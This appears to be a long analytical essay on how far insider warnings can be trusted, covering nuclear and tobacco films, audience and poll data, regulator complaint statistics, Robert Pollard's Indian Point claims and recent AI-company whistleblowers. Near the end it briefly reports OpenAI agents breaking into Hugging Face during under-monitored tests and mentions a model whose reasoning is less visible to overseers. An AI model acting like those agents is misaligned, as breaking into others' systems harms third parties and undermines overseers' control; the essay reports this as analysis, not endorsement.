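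Gillette's article included more detailed criticism from four nuclear advocates who had watched the film with a reporter. They found the technology generally realistic but thought the story made disaster look too easy. A turbine shutdown like the one that starts the film's accident happened about once a year at a typical plant, and only a long series of further failures could turn it into a meltdown. One engineer estimated that a large meltdown would take at least 60 hours, leaving time to evacuate the area, and that the containment would probably hold most of the radioactive material.

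The advocates also said the film made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission look weak. But Robert Pollard, the engineer who resigned from the commission in 1976, thought the film was too kind to the agency because it implied that an official investigation would do some good. Minor conceded that the film-makers had exaggerated one scene, in which the supervisor holds the control room for an hour before the company shuts down the reactor from outside.

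Gillette concluded that the film was fairly accurate about what could go wrong but gave no sense of how likely a serious accident was. The engineers and General Electric had disagreed mainly about that likelihood, so the film could alarm viewers without helping them decide who was right.

### Three Mile Island, 12 days later

*The China Syndrome* opened on 16 March 1979, and the accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March. In both, operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced its water supply when it needed more. The resemblance was partly luck, because the film-makers had reversed the mistake made at Dresden, where operators overfilled the reactor.

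Some articles, such as Birth.Movies.Death.'s *How THE CHINA SYNDROME Brought Down The Nuclear Power Industry* (2019), credit the film with an enormous effect. The pacifist War Resisters League's *Classic Revisited* argues instead that nuclear power "fell from the weight of its own weaknesses". The industry had been in an economic slump for four years when the film opened, so the film cannot have started the decline, although it could have made recovery harder.

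To separate the film's effect from the accident's, researchers would need polls from before the release, from the 12 days between the release and the accident, and from after the accident. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls taken after the accident and compares them with earlier ones. It describes no poll from those 12 days and none that compared people who had seen the film with people who had not.

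Even a comparison of viewers with non-viewers would be hard to interpret. People already worried about nuclear power may have been more likely to buy a ticket, and the accident gave people a new reason to go. The film took about $4.4 million in its opening weekend and $51.7 million in all, so most of its audience probably saw it after the accident. The film also affected news coverage. Deese recounts that the managing editor of the New York Daily News asked which of his reporters had seen it and sent the three who raised their hands to Pennsylvania. Deese considers it impossible to measure the two effects separately. The film journal Jump Cut complained that commentators had largely ignored the film's influence on public attitudes to the accident.

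A film can also influence people who never watch it. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and found that many attitudes had changed among both viewers and non-viewers. They suspected that publicity was partly responsible. *The China Syndrome* was heavily advertised and had famous stars, so non-viewers would not have been a clean comparison group for it either.

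The polls put a rough limit on how much the film worried people. In October 1978, and again in the week after the accident, Harris pollsters asked how safe nuclear plants were. The share who answered "not so safe" rose by only 2 percentage points, to 30 per cent, while the share who thought plants very or somewhat safe rose from 64 to 67 per cent. If the film and the accident both made people more worried, the film accounts for at most those 2 points. It could have had a larger effect only if the accident reassured people, perhaps because nobody died.

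Support for building more plants changed much more. In the Harris series, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for a time after the presidential commission on the accident reported in late October, and was back to 12 points by January 1980. The second fall came more than seven months after the film opened, which suggests that news about the accident caused the changes.

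Some opposition predated the film. In October 1978, 56 per cent of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) collected about 230 surveys in *Nuclear Power and the Public* and found that acceptance of a plant near home had declined steadily since the early 1970s. Support for nuclear construction in general had remained stable until the accident.

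The film may have influenced how people pictured a nuclear accident more than how many supported nuclear power. In *Rotten to the Core*, Shaw (2013) examines the film's role in shaping how the public understood Three Mile Island. Frightened relatives called people near the plant and talked about a "China syndrome", a phrase few Americans had known a month earlier.

### What The Insider changed

Michael Mann's film about Wigand starred Russell Crowe as Wigand and Al Pacino as the CBS producer Lowell Bergman. It cost $68 million, and its producers called it "a drama, not a documentary", according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO HOLLYWOOD*.

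The film reverses the order of two events. On screen, Wigand risks jail by testifying in Mississippi, and CBS's lawyers then object to broadcasting his interview. In reality, CBS had forbidden the broadcast weeks before he testified and had since promised to pay his legal costs. The film's order makes the network appear to abandon a man who has just risked his freedom. The film also gives his daughter asthma instead of spina bifida and replaces CBS's general counsel with a character who has an invented name. On the way to the deposition, Wigand passes what looks like a military cemetery. TeachWithMovies' teaching guide *The Insider* suggests that Mann may have been comparing him to a soldier going to his death for a good cause.

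Publicity for the film went further and called Wigand "a central witness in the $246 billion tobacco settlement". He had given important testimony in Mississippi's case but was only one of several influences on the settlements. The film opened in November 1999, a year after the last of those settlements and two months after the Justice Department filed its racketeering case, so it could not have helped bring about either.

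Brown & Williamson threatened to sue over the dramatisation, according to KCRW's *Fact, fiction, lawsuits and "The Insider"*. A company spokesman said the film had damaged its reputation as an ethical business, and a Louisville newspaper reported that the company was polling people who had seen it. Mike Wallace also objected that the film made him look too willing to accept CBS's decision.

Fewer people saw *The Insider* than its reputation suggests. It had earned about $29 million in the United States by late April 2000, or fewer than six million tickets at the average price of about $5. *Erin Brockovich*, a film about a legal clerk who exposes water pollution, earned more than four times as much.

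### The Melbourne audience study

In *Public reaction to the portrayal of the tobacco industry*, Dixon, Hill and colleagues (2001) compared people who saw *The Insider* with people who saw *Erin Brockovich*. They chose *Erin Brockovich* because it had a similar plot about a corporate cover-up but did not attack tobacco companies. In the foyers of two Melbourne cinemas, they questioned 182 people just before *The Insider* and 141 just before *Erin Brockovich*. They left out 55 people from the *Erin Brockovich* group who had already seen *The Insider*. They questioned 266 of the 323 again by telephone one to five weeks after the film, with an average gap of 11 days.

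| Average answer | *The Insider*, before and after | *Erin Brockovich*, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and ethics of a tobacco executive (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | 1.68, then 1.63 | 1.78, then 1.90 |
| Chance of smoking in a year's time (1 = none, 7 = certain) | 1.97, then 1.76 | 1.75, then 1.86 |

Tobacco executives' reputation was already so poor that the films had little room to lower it. Before the films, the audiences rated them less honest than politicians. The two groups' ratings moved apart slightly afterwards, but the difference could have been due to chance.

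Dixon and colleagues found clearer differences on questions they asked only after the films. Viewers of *The Insider* agreed more strongly that tobacco companies distort the truth about smoking and that news media are not always free to report on big companies, the film's other main theme. After allowing for age, sex, education, smoking and earlier views of tobacco executives, which film people saw explained about 5 per cent of the variation in opinions of the industry's conduct. The researchers had not asked these questions beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before the films.

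The figures for smoking cover only people who answered within two weeks. Expectations of smoking fell by 0.21 points after *The Insider* and rose by 0.11 after *Erin Brockovich*, a difference of 0.32 on a seven-point scale. About a third of that difference came from the rise in the comparison group. Julia Roberts smokes prominently in the opening titles of *Erin Brockovich*, so the film may have slightly encouraged smoking.

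A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the films had no effect. When Dixon and colleagues included people who answered later, the figure rose to 6.7 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that the effect may have lasted up to two weeks. They did not question the same viewers repeatedly, so they could not tell when the effect faded, and they measured viewers' expectations about smoking rather than their actual smoking.

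Viewers had also chosen which film to see, and the films opened almost three months apart, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The researchers worked for anti-smoking organisations, but they acknowledged these weaknesses and reported their non-significant results. Their study is evidence of a small, brief effect on an audience that already disliked the industry. They hoped that repeated exposure to such films would do more, but the study cannot show whether it would.

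### Heroes, villains and proven dangers

Karen Silkwood, a nuclear fuel plant worker, died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a union official and a New York Times reporter. Fonda had first wanted to film her story, according to Widescreenings' *‘The China Syndrome’ exposes the core of TV news clichés*. In *The China Syndrome*, a sound engineer is driving to a hearing with X-rays when someone forces his car off the road and takes them. *Silkwood* (1983) leaves the cause of the real crash open, but it shows headlights approaching from behind just before her death. Viewers can easily infer that she was murdered, though no investigation has identified a murderer.

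The hero of *The Challenger* (2013), the BBC's drama about the *Challenger* inquiry, is the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, demonstrated the problem with the seals at a televised hearing by putting a piece of O-ring in iced water. Allan McDonald had told the commission about the engineers' objection the day before, but in a closed session. Feynman's experiment gave the film-makers a scene that anyone could understand, though he did not have to oppose an employer.

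The Boeing documentary *Downfall* (2022) came out after both 737 MAX crashes and the House committee's report, so its makers could present the danger as fact. Film-makers have less reason to choose an insider whose warning is still disputed, which is one reason the well-known cases are not representative.

### A film about OpenAI

*Artificial*, directed by Luca Guadagnino, dramatises the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its characters include Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, senior figures at OpenAI who both left in 2024. MEAWW's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI drama 'Artifical' sets release date* reported that the film would premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026.

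*Artificial* had not reached ordinary cinemas by the start of December, so nobody could yet have measured its effect on a general audience. Heath (2026), in *New 'Artificial' trailer*, gave Christmas Day as the American release date, and Deleplace (2026), in *Artificial, le film sur OpenAI, sortira le 27 janvier 2027*, gave a French date a month later. A better test than the Melbourne study would invite people to a free screening, assign them at random to *Artificial* or another film, and question them several times over the following months.

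The film's change of distributor recalls the doubts about CBS's motives in 1995. Amazon MGM Studios developed *Artificial* but gave it up after Amazon agreed a $50 billion deal with OpenAI, and Neon bought it in June 2026. LiFO's *Η Neon ανέλαβε την ταινία του Λούκα Γκουαντανίνο* reports that Amazon MGM said another studio would serve the film better, and that Amazon has not linked the decision to the deal. Netflix, A24 and Focus Features also turned the film down, so Amazon may have had ordinary commercial doubts about it.

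## Whether the remembered cases are a fair sample

Film-makers, journalists, historians and people who compile lists of famous whistleblowers prefer insiders whose warnings came true, so the famous cases exaggerate how often insiders are right. Regulators' complaint files are less selective, because officials log a complaint before anyone knows how it will turn out. Officials confirm from under 10 per cent to almost 90 per cent of complaints, depending partly on who sifted them beforehand, but nobody has a comparable figure for warnings of catastrophe.

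### A thousand warnings

Selection bias arises when people pick or remember cases because of how they turned out. Suppose insiders give 1,000 warnings, and 100 are right. The public remembers half of the right ones, because a disaster or scandal follows, but only 2 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | All warnings | Remembered warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong | 900 | 18 |
| Share right | 10% | 74% |

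Anyone who judged insiders by the 68 remembered warnings would think they were right about three times in four, when they were actually right one time in ten. This conclusion would be wrong even if journalists reported every remembered case accurately.

The size of the error depends on how much likelier people are to remember a right warning than a wrong one. In this example they are 25 times likelier (50 per cent against 2 per cent), so:

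odds among remembered warnings = odds among all warnings × 25

Suppose one in ten insiders was right, and those who were right were 25 times as likely to become famous as those who were wrong. The odds that a famous insider was right are then 25 to 9, or 74 per cent. Conversely, if nine in ten famous insiders were right, the share of all insiders who were right would be about 26 per cent with a ratio of 25, 64 per cent with a ratio of 5, and 8 per cent with a ratio of 100. Nobody has measured the ratio, so the share of all insiders who were right cannot be estimated from the famous cases alone.

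Luck also affects which warnings people remember. If *Challenger* had landed safely, as it might well have, few people outside Thiokol and NASA would have heard of Boisjoly's objection.

### Thirty cases from lists of notable whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their thirty cases at random from two lists, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that helps whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case and recorded 58 details, including the person's job, the type of wrongdoing and the apparent motives. They relied mainly on interviews and established news outlets.

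The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud accounted for 23 per cent and safety violations for 20 per cent. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported it to someone outside. At least two-thirds spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their sample, since an anonymous source is less likely to become famous.

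Beri and Baker acknowledge a bias towards famous and successful disclosures, which drawing cases at random cannot remove, although it does keep researchers from choosing their favourites. One of the thirty cases is that of David Lochridge, who warned the submersible company OceanGate in 2018 that its vessel *Titan* might be unsafe. Most people first heard of him in June 2023, after *Titan* imploded and killed all five people aboard.

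A disclosure counts as a success here if it had some effect on the wrongdoing, even if not everything the whistleblower said was true. The sample also includes John Barnett, even though the FAA did not confirm his claim about oxygen systems at Boeing. It did confirm his claim about missing parts.

The lack of failed disclosures limits what the other findings can show. At least a third of the whistleblowers seemed to be acting partly on a grudge. Their cases show that someone with a grudge can still expose real wrongdoing, but not whether grudges are more common among people whose accusations are false, because the sample includes no such people. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had kept quiet. They also found that some of their results, such as the gradual move towards outside bodies, matched research that did not rely on famous cases. None of this gives a base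 rate, and they did not claim that it did.

### What regulators confirm

Two American regulators, the NRC and the FAA, publish figures on the complaints they receive. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 covers nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material. Malone analysed the FAA's reports to Congress for the Seattle Times in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*. AVweb's *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers* gives figures on complaints that the FAA's own employees took to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles disclosures by government staff.

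| Complaints | Share confirmed | What confirmation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety complaints to the FAA, 2020–23 | 8.5% | The FAA found a violation |
| Concerns about nuclear reactors, 2020–24 | 22% | The NRC substantiated the concern |
| Concerns about other users of nuclear material, 2020–24 | 47% | The NRC substantiated the concern |
| FAA employees' safety disclosures that the Office of Special Counsel referred for investigation, from 2007 | 89% | The Transportation Department substantiated at least part |

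Screening explains much of the highest figure. FAA employees made 89 safety disclosures, and the Office of Special Counsel referred 44 of them. The Transportation Department substantiated 39, which is 89 per cent of the referrals but 44 per cent of all the disclosures. Some of the 45 that were not referred may also have been true.

The lowest figure has the opposite problem, because it may leave out complaints that were correct. The FAA received 728 complaints and dismissed nearly four in ten before establishing the facts. It does this when a complaint contains too little information or repeats an allegation already under investigation. About 14 per cent of the remaining complaints led to a finding of a violation. The FAA has disputed parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower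 Complaints*.

The people with the strongest evidence may also avoid the official system. Santiago Paredes, a former inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, distrusted the FAA's process and took his concerns about 737 MAX fuselages to federal investigators as a witness in a shareholder lawsuit. Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, told Malone that his group advised everyone to avoid the FAA's programme "because it's a trap". Publicity also changes who complains. The FAA received more than 11 times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024 as in all of 2023, according to Fortune's *Boeing whistleblower alleges plane maker lost track faulty 737 parts* (2024). Any change in the share of confirmed complaints that year might therefore reflect who was complaining rather than a change in Boeing's factories.

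Regulators sometimes have to judge complaints about themselves. In 2019 a whistleblower alleged that many FAA inspectors who worked on the 737 MAX were not properly qualified. The FAA told Congress that the inspectors were qualified, but the Office of Special Counsel called the FAA's assertions "misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA misled Congress about its 737 Max safety inspectors, investigation finds* (2019).

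In another case, a whistleblower alleged that delays in the FAA's medical reviews had left about 1,200 people with certificates they might not be fit to hold. The FAA's own audit office investigated the complaint, according to a letter from the Office of Special Counsel to the president. The FAA concluded the alleged safety risk was unsubstantiated, and the Office of Special Counsel disagreed. According to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*, the FAA nevertheless increased its medical officers from 52 to 78. The FAA's figures could therefore count a complaint as unsubstantiated even though the agency had acted on it.

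### Why none of these shares is a base rate for catastrophe

Most of the complaints in these files are narrower than a warning of disaster. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, most of which contained one to three concerns. The largest categories were deliberate rule-breaking, retaliation against workers, and workplaces where people felt discouraged from raising problems. An inspector can investigate these by interviewing staff and reading records, as the NRC did when it confirmed that operators at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida felt discouraged from speaking up. Inspectors cannot substantiate a claim that reactors in general are too dangerous, because that depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

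Some of the complaints did not come from dissenting insiders. Nuclear companies reported 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, usually after finding possible misconduct by their own staff. The figure for other users of nuclear material includes complaints, many of them from consumers, about radioactive products on sale online. These complaints are probably easier to confirm than a concern about the inside of a reactor.

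These figures are most useful as a starting point for judging specific allegations. The earlier worked example started from a 10 per cent chance that a company had hidden a test failure, which was not generous, since it is close to the FAA's share and well below the NRC's. The files provide no such starting point for a forecast that an entire technology will cause a catastrophe.

Outcomes of retaliation complaints measure something different again. To get an NRC investigation, a worker must show four things:

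1. The worker raised a safety concern or did something else that the law protects.
2. The employer then took action against the worker.
3. The people responsible for that action knew what the worker had done.
4. It was at least part of their reason.

The outcome of a retaliation case does not depend on whether the safety concern was correct. Retaliation can be illegal even if the worker was wrong about a valve, and a worker who was right can lose because the manager had another reason for the dismissal.

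In 2024, 41 per cent of the retaliation complaints about reactors met this initial test. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed 26 per cent of the complaints that met the test, and in 83 per cent of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after being offered mediation or an investigation. A worker may withdraw because the case is weak, but also because they are exhausted or have found another job.

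The outcome can also depend on who decides. The FAA dismissed Jason Brock in 2020 for refusing to install runway lights, work he said he was not qualified to do safely. Its audit office rejected his complaint, but the federal board that hears civil servants' appeals later overturned the agency's decision. Malone reported that he was still fighting the FAA in court.

### Robert Pollard's warning about Indian Point

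Robert Pollard was a project manager at the NRC, where he coordinated the licensing review of the third reactor at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of Times Square. He worked for the regulator, not the company that ran the plant. He resigned on 13 January 1976. According to NRC (1976), the commission's chairman learned of it a few minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was filming an interview with the chairman. Wallace interviewed Jeffrey Wigand nearly 20 years later.

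Pollard claimed that the Indian Point reactors were susceptible to accidents that could cause "large-scale loss of life", according to *News, notes, & comment* (1976), an item in an engineers' newsletter. Time's *Science* quoted him as calling the plants "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, the chairman of their builder, Consolidated Edison, replied that the plant had operated for 12 years without harming the public. But most of that record came from the oldest reactor, which the NRC would not let restart until the company completed safety improvements. The second reactor had run for only about two years, and the third had not yet started up.

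In his report of 6 February, Pollard made detailed claims about the second and third reactors:

- **Containment valves.** Many pipes through the wall of the third reactor's containment lacked the valve arrangements that NRC rules specified, and some valves would not close automatically. He wrote that NRC specialists had told him they knew this, that other plants were no different and that it was too late to change the design.
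- **Flooded equipment.** Water collecting in the containment after an accident could submerge valve motors. The company planned to raise only a few of them.
- **Flying debris.** A broken pipe could make a coolant pump spin too fast and throw off pieces of its heavy flywheel.
- **Electrical cables.** Backup systems were too close together, so one event might disable both a system and its backup. In the second reactor, the cables ran through a single tunnel.

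He wrote that the electrical layout left only "sheer good luck" as a reason to expect that such a failure would not cause a very serious accident.

The NRC rejected nearly all of this. In a letter of 31 March that also covered the General Electric engineers, the NRC's William Dircks wrote that Pollard's points were "not new" and that a special task group had found that the agency had considered each one adequately. The task group's members worked for the agency Pollard was accusing, so a second review by New York's state government was more persuasive. In January 1977 the New York State Energy Office (1977) concluded that, with two exceptions, the NRC had evaluated the problems adequately before Pollard resigned and the plants had adequate safety margins. Its staff had consulted the company, the NRC and a research institute funded by the electricity industry, but their letter does not mention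 speaking to Pollard.

One exception concerned tornadoes. The NRC had calculated that the strongest tornado in its design rules had a 2 in 100 million chance of hitting the site each year, but it had not estimated the chance of a weaker, more common tornado that could still damage important buildings. The other exception was a pair of steam pipes, each with only one isolation valve, that did not seem to meet the NRC's requirements. This supported part of the first complaint in Pollard's report.

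Pollard also accused the NRC of hiding unresolved safety questions and failing to settle them. In 1996 POGO reported that certain high-priority issues had remained open for nearly 20 years, which gives some support to the second accusation. A yearly report on substantiated complaints would have to list Pollard's allegations separately, with a few marked as confirmed and most as rejected, whereas the public remembers only his warning of a disaster, if it remembers him at all.

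### Indian Point's later record

No catastrophe happened at Indian Point. In February 2000 a steam generator tube failed at the second reactor, releasing a small amount of radioactivity. The NRC told a county official in a letter that it had given the reactor twice as much scrutiny as any other plant (GlobeSt, *Spano gets assurances from NRC on safety of Indian Point 2*, 2001). In May 2015 a transformer exploded and caught fire at the third reactor. Grossman (2015), a journalist critical of nuclear power, called this one of many accidents at the site, "none catastrophic". The second reactor closed in April 2020 and the third a year later.

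After Pollard resigned, the two reactors operated for about 89 years between them. The chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe depends on the risk in each year:

| Yearly risk for each reactor | Chance of no catastrophe in 89 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 30. It does little to help distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000, which most people would consider far too high for a reactor near New York, from a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely in 1976 should have been only 52 per cent confident in the lower one by the time the plant closed.

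The much longer record of American plants as a whole is more informative. But Pollard argued that Indian Point was less safe than the NRC's rules allowed, so that record is only a rough guide to whether he was right.

If by "an accident waiting to happen" he meant that a disaster was likely within a few decades, he was probably wrong, but if he meant that the plant's safety depended too much on luck, the absence of an accident is hardly evidence against him. A meltdown at Indian Point in 1985 would have made him famous, but it would not have proved his estimate correct, since unlikely accidents sometimes happen. The best test of his claim is whether the cables, valves and pumps would have worked in an emergency, and the two reviews are more direct evidence of that than the plant's history.

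Insiders who were right once can also give later warnings that have not been confirmed. Arnold Gundersen, another of Beri and Baker's thirty, became chief engineer of Fairewinds, a group critical of nuclear power. In 2016 workers found damaged and missing bolts inside Indian Point's second reactor. Fairewinds' *Indian Point and the Mystery of The Missing Bolts* warned that such failures could lead to a meltdown in an emergency. The reactor closed without such an emergency. Some of the Boeing witnesses' fears about metal fatigue also remain unresolved.

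### When a doubtful warning is worth checking

An inquiry, like a precaution, can be worth paying for even when few warnings are right. Suppose only one warning in 100 is right, and each correct warning concerns a loss of $1 billion. An inquiry costs $1 million and has an even chance of finding a real danger in time to prevent the loss. A hundred inquiries would cost $100 million and prevent $500 million in losses on average. Inquiries would break even if one warning in 500 were right.

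New York State's staff reviewed Pollard's claims about Indian Point by reading documents, comparing the plant with the rules and talking to specialists. They disagreed with him on most points but found a gap in the tornado analysis and two questionable steam pipes. They could do this without first deciding whether the plant was heading for disaster.

The argument supports an inquiry, but not necessarily the remedy the insider wants. Closing Indian Point in 1976 would have cost far more than reviewing it, so closure needed stronger evidence. Inquiries also become less valuable when repeated. Once the NRC and the state had examined the same cables and valves, another review was worth paying for only if it had new data, better methods or more independent reviewers.

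Checking is also less useful when an investigation cannot settle the disagreement. Reviewers could establish whether a steam pipe had one valve or two, but a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000 had to be estimated, and two competent teams might have produced estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

Even quick checks take a lot of staff time when there are thousands of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the office sifting these tips has only 30 to 50 employees, which would mean at least 500 tips each. The commission rewarded 47 whistleblowers that year, fewer than one for every 500 tips, although many accurate tips earn no reward because they don't lead to a large enough penalty. An office with that workload has to reject most tips after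 a quick reading, and it will sometimes reject an accurate one.

Beri and Baker think false tips do little harm as long as investigators rarely act on them. If regulators too often punished companies over false tips, companies would expect punishment whether or not they obeyed the law and would have less reason to obey it.

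## Which conditions of the earlier cases recur for AI insiders

An inquiry can check some claims by AI insiders but not others. Insiders who accuse a company of specific conduct now have many of the advantages that the tobacco and Boeing witnesses had. Those who warn that AI could kill everyone have few of these advantages and are closer to the General Electric engineers in 1976. California's new whistleblower law mainly protects reports to officials and managers, but the best-known AI insiders have spoken to the public.

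### OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo announced in April 2024 that he had left OpenAI. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and that the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that employees who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or mention the agreement, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

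The day after the Vox article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI soon promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard agreement and to release former staff from them, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Altman said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take equity back, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions.

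Kokotajlo had helped expose a concealed fact that anyone with a copy of an agreement could confirm. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking his agreement, whereas OpenAI dropped its terms within days, without an order from any court or regulator. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear staff will be harder to keep if they come to see their employers as "the bad guys". He campaigns for more pressure of this kind, but his explanation fits how quickly OpenAI acted. OpenAI lost little by dropping the terms, so the episode is weak evidence that the same pressure would make it delay a valuable product.

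This is the clearest policy effect of any AI insider. People who had signed the agreements could not discuss the terms, so the terms might have stayed secret much longer if Kokotajlo had signed too. More than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have been released without saying so publicly. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June.

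### The Right to Warn letter and Saunders's testimony

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024. The letter combined a disputed judgment about risk, that people might lose control of AI and become extinct, with a factual complaint that contracts kept staff silent. The Vox article had already confirmed much of that complaint. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts broke federal whistleblower law. Five senators wrote to Altman about it. The commission has not said publicly whether it acted.

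William Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI, where he was on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In September 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that companies were rushing to build advanced AI without knowing how to make it safe. Experts dispute that judgment. He also testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The company's security records could confirm or refute that claim.

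### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not specify why, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His letter comes closest to a disputed risk judgment, but it was too vague to investigate.

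Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, gave a precise reason the same week. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, to which users had confided an "archive of human candor" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected it to break those promises eventually. The advertising plan was public, so she revealed no secret. Her forecast is disputed, but researchers could test it within a few years by checking whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

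Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure doesn't measure how many people believed the warning.

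Coxon's central warning was a disputed judgment about risk, but he also made a factual claim about what people inside the companies believed, and two colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

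Sharma and Monalisa rightly argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that this agreement made Coxon harder to dismiss as one alarmed researcher. General Electric had answered its engineers by pointing to confident colleagues, but Anthropic could not easily answer Coxon that way. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though someone could sign it without sharing Hubinger's estimate. Colleagues' opinions are also not fully independent of one another.

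People who have not resigned also give estimates like Hubinger's. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or at 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI.

David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). That judgment is disputed, but Robinson supported it with incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged. He thought the problem went deeper than "specific rules or new laws" (Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*). He wanted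 AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a catastrophe (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). The nuclear industry overhauled its own training only after the Three Mile Island accident.

In November, anonymous employees of OpenAI and Anthropic added to these warnings. They said that executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profit first when deciding what to release, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Their claims are mostly judgments about future decisions, and readers cannot take the employees' jobs or motives into account without knowing who they are.

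### Two ignored warnings and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives by email that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported them on 29 September in an article that DT Next also ran, as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously.

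The existence of the warnings was concealed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not mention them on 31 August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The break-in did much to vindicate the two employees. In October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This result supports the employees' view that monitoring mattered, although a company can more easily detect an attack it already knows about. Boisjoly's 1985 memo led to a task force, whereas OpenAI's staff said their emails led to no extra security measures.

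On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had been looking for the source of an article about Astra, a new model whose design made its reasoning less visible to people. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and they replied that they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

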